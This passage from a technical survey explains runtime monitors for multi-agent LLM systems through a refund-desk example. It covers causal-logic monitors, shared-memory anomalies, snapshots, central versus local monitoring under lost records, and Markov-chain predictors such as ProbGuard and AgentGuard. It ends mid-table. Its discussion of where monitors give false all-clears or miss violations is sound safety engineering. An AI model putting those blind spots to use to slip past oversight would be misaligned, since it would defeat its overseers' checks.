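Bollig's main example is an agent that may merge a software patch only if the tests have passed. An adapted condition for the paying agent would be

@Checking.number = number ∧ @Checking((status ≠ refused ∧ status ≠ checking) S status = approved)

The left part requires the checking agent's latest visible event to concern the same request number. The right part requires an approval with no visible refusal or new check after it. In the case of the delayed record, the condition is true just before the payment. In the case of the unread approval, the paying agent cannot see any event from the checking agent, so the condition is false and the workflow takes another branch, such as waiting.

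Negation can mislead engineers because missing information makes an atomic condition false. For example, ¬(@Checking.status = refused) is true if nothing has arrived from the checking agent. A condition for payment should therefore require an approval, not just the absence of a refusal.

Each agent runs its own monitor. The monitor stores a vector clock, the values of variables that conditions read from other agents, and the truth value of every subformula at each agent's latest visible event. It handles a new event as follows:

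1. If the event is the receipt of a message, compare the attached clock with the local one. For each agent on which the attached clock is ahead, copy the attached values. Then raise the local clock as described above.
2. Keep a copy of the agent's own truth values from its previous event.
3. Add one to the agent's own counter and update its variables.
4. Evaluate every subformula. For "since", use φ₁ S φ₂ ≡ φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ Y(φ₁ S φ₂)), which needs only the current values and the copy from step 2.
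5. Store the results. If the event is the sending of a message, attach the clock and the stored values.

Bollig proves that the value computed at any event equals the formula's truth value under the definitions in the table. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, but not the step from its mathematical functions to the finite tables in the Python code. The result holds even if messages arrive out of order, because an older message can't overwrite newer values. The counters can grow without limit, so the monitor is not strictly a finite state machine. In practice, a time limit on each run bounds the counters.

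The theorem guarantees a correct answer only about visible events. Suppose the checking agent withdraws its approval, but the withdrawal message is still on the way when the paying agent decides. The condition is true for the events the paying agent can see, so the desk pays. Bollig accepts the same outcome for the patch, where a monitor with a global log would have blocked the merge. To prevent such a payment, the shop would need a stronger protocol, for example one in which the checking agent can't withdraw an approval once payment has begun.

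The evaluation mainly measures how much time and message data the monitor adds. In the patch example, with four agents and 16 subformulas, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 KB to each message. For a formula with 16 atomic conditions, the added data rose from 1.1 KB with two agents to 17 KB with 32. Bollig also had a coding agent with the model GPT-6 Astra write two small workflows, three times each. All six final versions gave the expected results, although one draft applied "since" to the wrong agent's history until the coding agent's own tests exposed the error. The evaluation does not measure how many bad decisions the conditions prevent in real use.

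### Anomalies in shared memory

The refund agents also exchange information through the case file, and reading a shared file leaves no message with a vector clock attached. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, studies what can go wrong there. In the model, agents share a memory of named cells and a list of available tools. Each operation has three phases:

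1. In the read phase, the agent copies the values of some cells and the current list of tools.
2. In the generation phase, the language model works out what to write and which tool to use. This can take seconds or minutes, and other agents may change the memory meanwhile.
3. In the write phase, the agent's changes to the memory take effect all at once.

Khan formally defines four anomalies. An agent may write something based on an outdated value (stale generation), choose a tool that disappears before the agent acts (phantom tool), rely on another operation that the system later cancels (causal cascade), or have its actions take effect in the wrong order (tool-effect reordering).

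Stale generation occurs when there are operations *i* and *j* by different agents, and a cell *c* that *i* reads and *j* writes, such that

read_time(i) < write_time(j) < write_time(i)

and the value that *i* read from *c* differs from the value that *j* wrote. Suppose a customer who has asked for 40 euros decides to keep one of the items:

| Time | Intake agent | Paying agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
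| 0 | – | Reads the amount, 40 euros |
| 1 | Changes the amount to 25 euros | Still generating |
| 2 | – | Records a payment of 40 euros |

This is a stale generation because 0 < 1 < 2 and 40 ≠ 25. The monitor for objective 1 outputs "holds" because an approval came first. A snapshot of the case file taken at time 0 would not reveal the problem either, because 40 euros was the correct amount then.

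One remedy is locking, which stops other agents from changing a cell while an operation uses it. Another is to check just before writing whether the cells the agent read have changed, and to start again if they have. For a payment, the check must come before the transfer.

In one of Khan's tests, three GPT-4o agents handled support tickets. Stale generation occurred in 33% of sessions without protection, in none with locking, and in 3% with a check that skipped operations that wrote nothing. Locking raised the cost of this workload by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another workload, checking before writing used about 8% more tokens. Khan designed the workloads to vary how often the anomaly occurs, so the rates don't indicate how common it is in practice.

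A stale value doesn't always affect an agent's decision. When Khan reran model calls with the current value in place of the missing or outdated one, a reviewing agent's decision changed in all 43 cases and an editing agent's in none of 100. The formal model assumes that a language model's input determines its output. The reruns address a weakness of that assumption, which the formal proofs don't depend on.

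### What the machine checks covered

Khan used three verification tools:

| Tool | What it checked | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLC, a model checker | Each of the four anomalies can occur in the model | At most two agents, two cells and four operations |
| TLAPS, a proof system | Stronger consistency levels include the weaker ones | This follows almost directly from the definitions |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust programs | The detectors match their formal definitions, and three methods prevent stale generation | One method works only if every operation writes something, and the proofs assume that the operating software's locks work |

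The detector for causal cascades matches a broader condition than the anomaly, so it can raise false alarms. Verus also checked separate programs that prevent the other three anomalies. In total it checked 274 proof obligations, the individual statements a verifier must prove. These checks are strong evidence about the programs and their model, but they don't show that the model resembles the systems people use.

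Khan proposes the model and does not derive it from any existing framework. It has a single shared memory, whereas agents in Microsoft's AutoGen framework keep their own state and exchange messages. LangGraph and Letta do offer shared state, and they refresh an agent's copy at each generation step. Khan concludes that this prevents stale generation between agents. But the paper also describes a test on unmodified LangGraph in which one of two parallel steps saved a summary of text that the other had already replaced. The two findings are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how well LangGraph protects against stale generation.

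Khan also searched a public collection of 1,242 multi-agent runs. The software could parse 600 of them and found no stale generation. Few of these runs had agents reading and writing shared cells in the way the anomaly requires.

Simpler errors were easier to produce. When four Letta agents added entries to one shared block of memory at the same time, later writes overwrote 18 of 24 additions. A LangGraph component that runs several tool calls at once also let their effects occur out of order. With GPT-4o mini, this happened in 22 of 30 turns, though Khan simulated the tools and their delays. The component always returned the results in the order of the calls, so a monitor that read only those results could not have detected the change in order.

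### Snapshots of running agents

Sometimes an operator wants to know what the agents are currently doing. No observer can record all their states at the same instant, because the first agent may have changed state by the time the request reaches the last one. A snapshot algorithm assembles a consistent global state from separate recordings.

*Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (Biswas) describes a snapshot algorithm for agents that call other agents. Each agent logs its state changes and messages. To take a snapshot for time *t*, the algorithm collects the top agent's log up to *t*, then the logs of the agents it called, and so on down the hierarchy. It reads the called agents' logs up to *t* plus the largest difference between clocks. Otherwise, if a sender's clock ran fast, the snapshot could show that a message was received but not that it was sent. The logs also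 show which messages are still waiting.

The table lists the four types of question that Biswas distinguishes, with examples from the refund desk.

| Type | Example | Can a snapshot answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | Has the checking agent approved request A? | Yes, but asking that agent is enough |
| Composite | Have both the checking agent and the paying agent finished with request A? | Yes, if the answer can't change back to "no" |
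| Historical | How many times has the paying agent paused? | Yes, as of a time in the past |
| Relationship | What was the checking agent's state when the paying agent paid? | Only if the snapshot caught that moment |

The restriction on composite questions is necessary because a snapshot shows a state that could have occurred but may not have. If the snapshot shows that both agents have finished, they have certainly finished by now. But if it shows both agents busy, they may never have been busy at the same time.

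Objective 1 concerns how events relate to each other, so occasional snapshots are a poor way to check it. Vector clocks on individual events work better because they show what had reached the paying agent when it paid. Biswas assumes synchronised clocks and reports no experiment.

Recording a single agent takes some coordination too. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's working environment, waits for running tool calls to finish and blocks new ones while it takes a snapshot. It can do this while the agent waits for a response from the language model, which hides much of the delay. Even a consistent snapshot may not be a good point to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that it can contain a plan whose assumptions are out of date. After a restart, the paying agent might continue with a payment that the customer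 no longer wants.

### One central monitor or one at each agent

Suppose the shop runs two agents that pay refunds, each on a different machine, and limits refunds to 2,000 euros a day. Each agent pays 1,200 euros on the same day. A separate monitor at each agent detects no violation, although the total is 2,400 euros. A central monitor can add the payments, but only if it receives both records.

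Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove a limit on what any monitor can do here. If a violation involves events from at least two agents and records can get lost, no monitor can have all three of these properties:

- soundness: it never gives a false alarm or a false all-clear
- decisiveness: it never answers "unknown"
- availability: it always answers by its deadline

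The proof compares a run in which the second agent pays 1,200 euros and the record is lost with a run in which that agent pays nothing. The monitor receives the same records in both, so any definite answer is wrong in one of them. A sound monitor with a deadline must therefore be able to answer "unknown". This verdict means that evidence about the past may be missing, whereas "undecided" means that future events could still settle the answer.

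In their protocol, each agent numbers its events and regularly sends a short report with its latest number and the time. The monitor can then detect a lost record from a gap in the numbers, or a silent agent from a missing report. It gives a definite all-clear only for the period in which it has every agent's events. In the refund desk example, the checking agent's report would show two events while the monitor had only one, so the monitor would answer "unknown" until the delayed record of the approval arrived. However, the protocol orders events by timestamp, so it would not detect that the paying agent had not read an approval.

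Kekatos and colleagues tested the protocol on a surveillance swarm of four robots whose plans came from a language model. Separate monitors at each robot gave a false all-clear in all nine incidents, an ordinary central monitor did so in three, and the protocol did so in none. The reports took up 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per time window. The monitor gave a false all-clear at 25 of 72 checks without the reports and at none with them, though with them it returned "unknown" at 26 of 69 checks. The swarm was small and the researchers simulated part of the communication, so these rates may not apply to other systems.

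A central monitor also depends on the machines that relay records to it. In one experiment, a relay machine was destroyed together with the records it had not yet forwarded. If that machine had numbered the events, the monitor gave false all-clears for 22 time steps, until the mission ended. If the robots had numbered their own events, it gave them for seven. Limiting each all-clear to the period with complete records eliminated the false ones, but verdicts then lagged 4.3 steps behind on average. The lost records could be recovered only if the robots kept copies until the central monitor confirmed receipt.

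Local monitors can also check shared rules by exchanging information with each other. In *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, Bauer and Falcone (2011) divide a temporal formula among local monitors, which detect violations without a central collector. In their experiments, this added little delay and took considerably fewer messages than sending everything to one place. *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014) provides software for comparing local and central monitoring. It measures delay as the number of extra events local monitors need to reach the central monitor's verdict.

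| Arrangement | Delay | Message cost | Effect of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central monitor | Until the records arrive | One record per relevant event | Lost records can cause wrong verdicts, and losing the monitor stops all checks |
| Central monitor with numbered events and reports | Until every agent's records are complete | Also one short report per agent and time window | Lost records lead to "unknown" |
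| Separate local monitors | None | None | Losing one affects only that agent, but rules about several agents go unchecked |
| Local monitors with Causal Past Logic | None, since each uses what has already arrived | Extra data on every message | A lost message leaves the receiver with older information |

For the refund desk, objective 1 should be checked at the paying agent, where a condition in Causal Past Logic can stop a payment based only on information that has reached that agent. The daily limit needs a central monitor because neither paying agent sees the other's payments. Objective 2 also needs a central monitor, because a forgotten request produces no event for a local monitor to react to.

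## Estimate the probability of a coming violation

While the checking agent works on a request, the monitor for objective 1 reports *undecided*, whether a payment without approval is very unlikely or almost certain to come next. A probabilistic monitor also reports the estimated probability of a violation, so that the shop can act before the money has gone. Engineers calculate this probability from a state machine whose transition probabilities they estimate from earlier runs.

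### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a state machine whose transition probabilities depend only on the current state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, define a discrete-time Markov chain as a tuple

(S, P, s₀, AP, L)

where S is a finite set of states, s₀ the initial state, and P(s, s′) the probability that s′ comes directly after s. The probabilities of leaving or staying in a state add up to 1. AP is a set of atomic propositions, and L gives the propositions that are true in each state. "Discrete-time" means that the chain moves in steps, here one per event, and ignores how long each step takes.

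Suppose a request is in the state *checking*, and past runs give these (invented) probabilities for the next step:

- The run proceeds properly, with an approval or a refusal: 0.90
- The checking agent retries the check: 0.08
- The desk pays without approval: 0.02

The risk is slightly higher than 2%, because every retry creates another opportunity for a violation. Let x be the probability that the request eventually ends in a violation. If no violation can follow a proper step, then

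x = 0.02 + 0.08x

and so x = 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%.

The same answer comes from counting visits. A request visits *checking* 1 / 0.92 ≈ 1.09 times on average, and each visit carries a risk of 0.02. For chains with many states, the calculation uses matrices:

x = (I − Q)⁻¹ R

Q holds the transition probabilities among the states that every run eventually leaves for good, and R holds each state's probability of moving directly to a violation. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are the expected numbers of visits to these states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies this formula to the probability that an agent completes its task, and opens with the example of a refund agent.

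The condition about proper steps matters because the desk could still pay by mistake after a refusal. If a proper step left a 1% risk of a later violation, x would be (0.02 + 0.90 × 0.01) / 0.92, or about 3.2%.

The probability of an eventual violation also depends on when the process ends. The 2.2% applies to one request, which the desk eventually closes. Over 100 independent requests, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 0.0217)¹⁰⁰, or about 89%. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) used a chain with a *violated* state but no *finished* state, so the probability of an eventual violation was 1 from every state. It therefore used the probability of a violation within the next five steps.

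In principle, engineers could take the probabilities from the language model itself, which assigns one to every possible next token. Gross and colleagues do this for short texts, with one state per text. They limit the number of states by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step. For Google's Gemma model, three tokens cover 90% of the probability on average. But three options per token give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, texts of 20 tokens, and at 90% per step those texts would cover only 12% of the total probability.

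### Markov decision processes

A Markov chain does not distinguish between what an agent chooses and what happens to it. A Markov decision process does. In each state, the agent picks an action *a*, and P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that s′ comes next. Suppose the checking agent can either open the receipt or rely on the intake agent's summary of it:

| Action | Proper step | Retry | Violation | Eventual violation if the agent always chooses this |
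| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the receipt | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| Rely on the summary | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 3.4% |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixing the policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain. If the agent picks each action half the time, the transition probabilities average 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, as in the earlier chain. Without a fixed policy, the model gives only a range for the probability of a violation, from 1.1% to 3.4%.

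### Probabilistic temporal logic

Engineers write questions about such models in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts the LTL operators F and G inside a probability operator P. The table shows the answers for a request in the *checking* state.

| Formula | Meaning | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P≤0.05 [F violation] | An eventual violation has a probability of at most 5% | true |
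| P≥0.99 [G ¬violation] | The run stays free of violations with a probability of at least 99% | false (97.8%) |
| P=? [F violation] | How probable is an eventual violation? | 2.2% |
| Pmax=? [F violation] | How probable is it if the agent makes the worst choices? | 3.4% |

The last query needs the decision process, and the others use the chain. An LTL monitor checks events that have already occurred, whereas a PCTL answer comes from a model of what may happen, so its accuracy depends on the model's states and probabilities.

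### AgentGuard learns while the agent runs

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, presents a Python framework that builds a Markov decision process during operation. It works as follows:

1. A developer lists the states, actions and PCTL properties in a configuration file and adds a function call to the agent's code. Each call logs one event, consisting of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed.
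2. A background thread counts these events and updates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.
3. The thread periodically passes the model to Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models, and Storm calculates an answer for each property.
4. AgentGuard prints the answers and can call a function chosen by the developer when one crosses a threshold.

With learning during operation, the shop doesn't have to collect traces beforehand, but early estimates are unstable. If the desk has recorded one violation in 50 checks and the next check produces another, the estimate jumps from 2.0% to 3.9%. After many checks, estimates based on simple frequencies change too slowly. Suppose a new model raises the violation rate from 2% to 10% after 10,000 checks. A hundred checks later, the overall estimate is still only about 2.1%. Koohestani mentions learning algorithms for changing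 environments as a remedy.

The demonstration uses RepairAgent, a single agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. In the learned model, after forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and searches for similar function calls 25% of the time. Koohestani proposes three queries: the maximum probability of a successful fix, the minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes, and the maximum probability that it never writes a fix. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but it includes no measurements of accuracy or overhead.

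Koohestani treats the maximum success probability as a prediction of whether the agent will fix the bug, but it assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. A low value is a good reason to stop, since even the best choices would probably fail, but a high value is weak evidence that an agent that often chooses badly will succeed. To predict how such an agent will do, an engineer would have to set the policy to the observed 75% and 25% and query the resulting chain. For violations, the maximum is more useful because it gives the worst case.

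AgentGuard's developers must also define the states by hand. *ATLAS* (2026) contrasts this with its own approach, in which a language model helps group recorded situations into states before a program learns the transitions.

### ProbGuard learns before the agent runs

ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues first released in 2025 as Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain in advance and keeps it fixed during operation. The latest version of the paper is due to appear at a software engineering conference in October 2026.

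A domain expert first supplies predicates, which are statements that are either true or false. In the paper's main example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time away has reached the limit". Each state is a list of truth values, one for each predicate, so *n* predicates give at most 2ⁿ states. The expert also rules out impossible states and transitions.

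ProbGuard then counts transitions in recorded traces and estimates each probability as

P(sⱼ | sᵢ) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed transitions from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of observed transitions out of state i, and kᵢ is the number of transitions that the expert's rules permit from state i. Wang and colleagues set α to 1. This technique, called Laplace smoothing, gives possible but unobserved events a probability above zero. If the refund desk had recorded 30 checks without a violation, the estimate would be (0 + 1) / (30 + 3), or about 3.0%. With so little data and no observed violations, the 3.0% comes entirely from the smoothing.

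During operation, ProbGuard finds the current state and runs a reachability query, P=? [G ¬unsafe], which gives the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes, for example by adding a warning to the agent's prompt. A larger θ makes the monitor stricter. With θ = 0.9, a request in *checking* would raise no alarm, because its probability of staying safe is 97.8%.

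For rules with deadlines, ProbGuard pairs each state of the chain with the current value of a countdown. The refund desk could do the same for objective 2. A request in *checking* with two events left would then have a higher estimated probability of missing the deadline than one with 15 left.

A learned chain is "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability computed from it for the query differs from the true one by at most ε. Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns such a chain if it collects traces until every state has been visited enough times. But in their experiments they collected only 30 traces per scenario or task, so this guarantee does not cover the results that follow.

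### How well ProbGuard predicted violations

The first test domain was Apollo, a simulated self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control code. It contains no language model. Wang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a vehicle is to breaking a rule. The table gives the average warning time in seconds before each violation.

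| Scenario | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver, strictest setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first situation | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Red light, second situation | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, third situation | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, first situation | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Collision, second situation | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
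| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

ProbGuard warned before every violation at both thresholds. But at θ = 0.7 it also flagged every safe run, so its warnings did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones, and the 38.66 seconds do not show that it can predict violations. It flagged 75% of safe runs at θ = 0.5 and none at θ = 0.3.

The column for θ = 0.3 is therefore the one to judge by, and its results are less impressive. Three of its seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. Compared with REDriver's strictest setting, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. Wang and colleagues reasonably argue that ProbGuard is easier to use, because REDriver's thresholds mix quantities with different units, such as speed and distance, whereas a probability always lies between 0 and 1.

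In the second domain, a GPT-4o mini agent carried out household tasks in a simulator. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of tasks. When ProbGuard halted the agent at θ = 0.9, only 2.60% of runs were unsafe, but task completion fell to 10.42%. When ProbGuard added a warning to the prompt instead, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.74% of tasks.

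These results depend on both the quality of the predictions and the effect of the interventions. A monitor that halted every run at the first step would have no unsafe runs. The results with warnings in the prompt are better evidence that the predictions were useful, because unsafe runs fell by 65% while the agent still completed about 80% as many tasks. Wang and colleagues also report a 12% saving in tokens compared with AgentSpec, a monitor with hand-written rules.

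Calculating the probability took about 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tasks. Because the chain doesn't change, ProbGuard can calculate each state's probability once and look it up later, which reduced the overhead to 5–28 milliseconds for up to 16 states and to less than 50 milliseconds for 32. In the driving tests, the overhead was about 100 milliseconds. Any of these delays would be minor at a refund desk, where agents take seconds to write a message.

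### How many visits an estimate needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple sample size for one transition probability. Suppose the desk observes *n* independent visits to *checking*, and a fraction p̂ of them ends in a violation. If the true probability is p, then

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most δ = 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

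With ε = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.005, so the desk needs 738 visits. With ε = 0.01, it is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 visits. Reducing the error to a fifth takes 25 times as many visits.

The formula covers one probability at a time. If the engineers want 95% confidence that the estimates for all three transitions out of *checking* are accurate, they can divide δ by three, which raises the required number of visits from 738 to 958. The visits must also be independent. Three retries of the same request involve the same customer's letter, so they provide less information than three separate requests.

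### Rare violations and rarely visited states

An error of 0.05 is too large to be useful when the true probability is 0.02, because the estimate could be anything from 0 to 0.07. Even with an error of 0.01, the estimate could range from 0.01 to 0.03. For an error of 0.002, a tenth of the true value, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 461,000 visits.

This figure is pessimistic because the inequality doesn't use the fact that rare events vary less in absolute terms. A normal approximation gives

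n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε²

or about 18,800 visits. The underlying problem remains, because for a fixed relative error the required number grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. A violation ten times as rare needs about ten times as many visits.

Small samples often contain no violation. If the true probability of a violation is 2% per visit, the chance of seeing none in 30 visits is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. After 30 visits without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true probability is still 9.5%.

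Some states also occur too rarely to yield enough observations. About 8% of requests reach a first retry, so the desk needs about 9,200 requests to observe 738 first retries. If each retry led to another with probability 0.08, one request in 1,953 would reach a third retry, and observing 738 third retries would take about 1.4 million requests.

Small errors in transition probabilities can cause a large error in the estimated probability of a violation. For example, suppose a model estimates that at each step the system stays in its current state with probability 0.999, moves to a violation with probability 0.0001, and ends safely with probability 0.0009. The estimated probability of an eventual violation is 0.0001 / 0.001, or 10%. If the true probabilities of a violation and a safe end are 0.0002 and 0.0008 per step, the correct figure is 20%, so errors of 0.0001 in these two transitions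 put the estimate off by 10 percentage points.

ProbGuard's bound includes a factor for this amplification, and the required number of visits grows with its square. In the driving tests, some states had a probability above 99.9% of repeating, and the factor reached 10⁷ to 10⁸, which makes the bound unattainable in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend plain frequencies for driving, with a guarantee that covers only the reachability query used during operation. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they calculate these requirements:

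| Domain | Traces required | Traces collected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks, with smoothing | 530 to about 100,000 | 30 |
| Driving, with plain frequencies | 185 to 1,016 | 30 |

If the shop can't collect enough data, it should at least show the uncertainty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* calculates an interval for every transition probability. For one agent design, the estimated probability of moving from a *retry* state directly to success is 3.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 9.2%.

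A model checker can work with such ranges. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how Storm handles interval models, in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound. If the desk's violation probability lies between 0.01 and 0.03 and its retry probability between 0.06 and 0.10, the probability of an eventual violation lies between 1.1% and 3.3%. A cautious monitor would compare the upper figure with its threshold. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) develops a learning method for cautious monitors of this general type that are guaranteed to converge to an ideal one.

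### When the third retry is worse than the first

More data does not help if the chain's basic assumption is wrong. The chain for the refund desk gives every request in *checking* the same 2.2%, whether the agent is checking it for the first time or the fourth. Suppose the desk examines 10,000 requests and allows at most three retries:

| Attempt | Requests | Proper step | Another retry | Violation | Violation now or later |
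| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First check | 10,000 | 9,150 | 700 | 150 | 2.2% |
| First retry | 700 | 545 | 120 | 35 | 9.6% |
| Second retry | 120 | 58 | 50 | 12 | 26.7% |
| Third retry | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 40.0% |

Overall, the 10,870 attempts have the same probabilities as before: 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The chain's prediction of 2.2% is also correct for new requests, since 217 of the 10,000 ended in a violation. Comparing the overall prediction with the overall result would therefore not reveal that the chain's prediction is too low by a factor of 18 for a request at its third retry.

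There are two likely explanations. The agent's earlier mistakes may remain in its conversation and mislead it again, or difficult letters may both need more retries and cause more violations. The table looks the same in either case because the state *checking* leaves out something that affects what happens next.

The solution is to include the attempt number in the state, which splits the one *checking* state into four. With θ = 0.9, the monitor would then raise an alarm at the second retry, where the probability of staying safe is 73.3%. With the original chain, it would never raise one. Even with the new chain, the alarm could prevent only 32 of the 217 violations, because the other 185 happen earlier. The third retry was visited only 50 times, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about 19 percentage points around the 40% estimate. That range excludes 2.2% but is too wide to give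 a precise figure.

Engineers can test for such problems by comparing a simple model with a more detailed one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for extra parameters:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the simple and the detailed model, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A negative value favours the detailed model. For the table above, the difference between one *checking* state and four is about −330, which is overwhelming evidence against the single state.

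The choice of detailed model matters. A common test compares the chain with a second-order chain, whose transition probabilities also depend on the previous state. A second-order chain would separate the first check from the retries, but it would still treat the first and third retries alike, because the previous state is *checking* for both. The choice of test also matters. In 15 sets of simulated traces with second-order dependence, the Akaike criterion detected the dependence every time, while a test that compared only the times to success always missed it.

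Real agents also violate this assumption. Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and assigned each situation one of five risk levels. A chi-squared test clearly rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. A first-order chain, which uses only the current level, predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time. Second- and third-order chains, which use the last two and three levels, were correct 81.6% and 83.6% of the time.

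The combined chain also gave a run at the level *mild* a higher chance of a violation within five steps (46.3%) than a run at *critical* (29.5%). The chain did not account for the type of task, and many *mild* situations came from communication tasks, in which every run ended in a violation. With a separate chain for each type of task, higher risk levels had higher probabilities of a violation, as expected.

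The resulting monitor detected 94.7% of violations in 72 test runs and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A second-order version had the same rates, which Dhodapkar and Pishori take as evidence that the extra memory has no practical benefit. A simpler explanation is that both versions mostly distinguish between task types. Of the 186 violations in the full dataset, 180 occurred in communication and data-handling tasks. A rule that flagged every run of those two types and no others would detect 96.8% of violations and flag 11.7% of safe runs, without a Markov chain. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether history matters for a desk that handles only one type of task.

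Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in ProbGuard. Their correctness bound limits the error from having too few traces, but not the error from states that leave out something important. At the refund desk, a million more requests would make the 2.2% estimate more precise but would not correct its error for the third retry.

### No evaluation with several agents

Neither AgentGuard nor ProbGuard has been tested with several language model agents. RepairAgent is a single agent, each household task had one agent, and the driving system has no language model. Koohestani leaves multi-agent systems to future work and suggests stochastic games, which extend Markov decision processes to several decision-makers. Other research doesn't provide a multi-agent test either. ProbGuard is the only probabilistic monitor in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic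 review of 38 studies, but the review's original search missed AgentGuard.

Probabilities are harder to define and to estimate when a system has several agents. In the run where the paying agent never read the approval, the events could have occurred in six orders, and the payment came before the approval in three of them. A Markov chain that treats the orders as equally likely gives a violation probability of 50%, while a decision process that treats the order as a free choice gives a range from 0 to 100%. The true probability depends on how fast each agent works, which may change with the number of customers.

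Engineers also can't build one chain per agent and multiply the resulting probabilities unless the agents' errors are independent. Suppose the checking agent and the paying agent each miss a false claim of approval 10% of the time. Both fail in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but they could both fail in as many as 10% if the same letters mislead them, perhaps because they use the same language model.

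## Bring uncertainty scores into the monitor

The refund desk's Markov chain gives every first check the same risk of a violation, whether the customer's receipt is clear or illegible. An uncertainty score adds information about the individual case, and objective 3 depends on one. But the desk can be uncertain about several different things:

- whether an agent's answer is right, for example whether the checking agent should have approved the refund
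- which state the system is in, for example whether "Fine by me" means that the agent has approved it
- whether the model contains the right states, for example when a customer withdraws a request and the machine has no state for that

Rechecking the receipt could show whether the approval was right. If approvals were sent as structured messages, it would be clear whether one had been given at all. If the state-machine model is missing a state, the engineers have to change the model.

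A single uncertainty score doesn't show why an answer is uncertain, and the right response depends on the cause. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, whereas missing knowledge calls for a search.

### Scores for a single answer

The first score comes from the model's token probabilities. For an output of L tokens, the average log-probability is

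s = (1/L) Σ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the prompt and zₜ the t-th token. Taking exp(s) gives a number between 0 and 1. If an approval consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, then exp(s) is 0.71, and an uncertainty score of 1 − exp(s) is 0.29. But the 0.5 may only mean that the model could equally well have written "accept" instead of "approve".

Measuring agreement between samples avoids this problem. The desk has the checking agent decide the same case ten times and counts the decisions. If eight runs approve and two refuse, agreement is 0.8 and the uncertainty score is 0.2.

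Semantic entropy also uses repeated samples, but groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m)

Here p(m) is the share of samples with meaning m. Eight approvals and two refusals give H = 0.50, and ten identical decisions give H = 0.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers. Suppose the shop has 99 old requests with known correct decisions. For each request, the engineers calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct decision. The 90th smallest result is the cutoff q. For a new request, the set contains every decision with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, probabilities of 0.8 for approval and 0.2 for refusal give the set {approve}, while 0.6 and 0.4 give {approve, refuse}. The set contains the correct decision for at least 90% of requests on average if the old and new requests are exchangeable, meaning that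 their order carries no information. KnowNo, a robot planner that Lin and colleagues describe, acts when the set contains one action and asks for help when it contains several.

The simplest method is to ask the agent how confident it is. The table compares all five.

| Score | Access needed | Cost | What it doesn't measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
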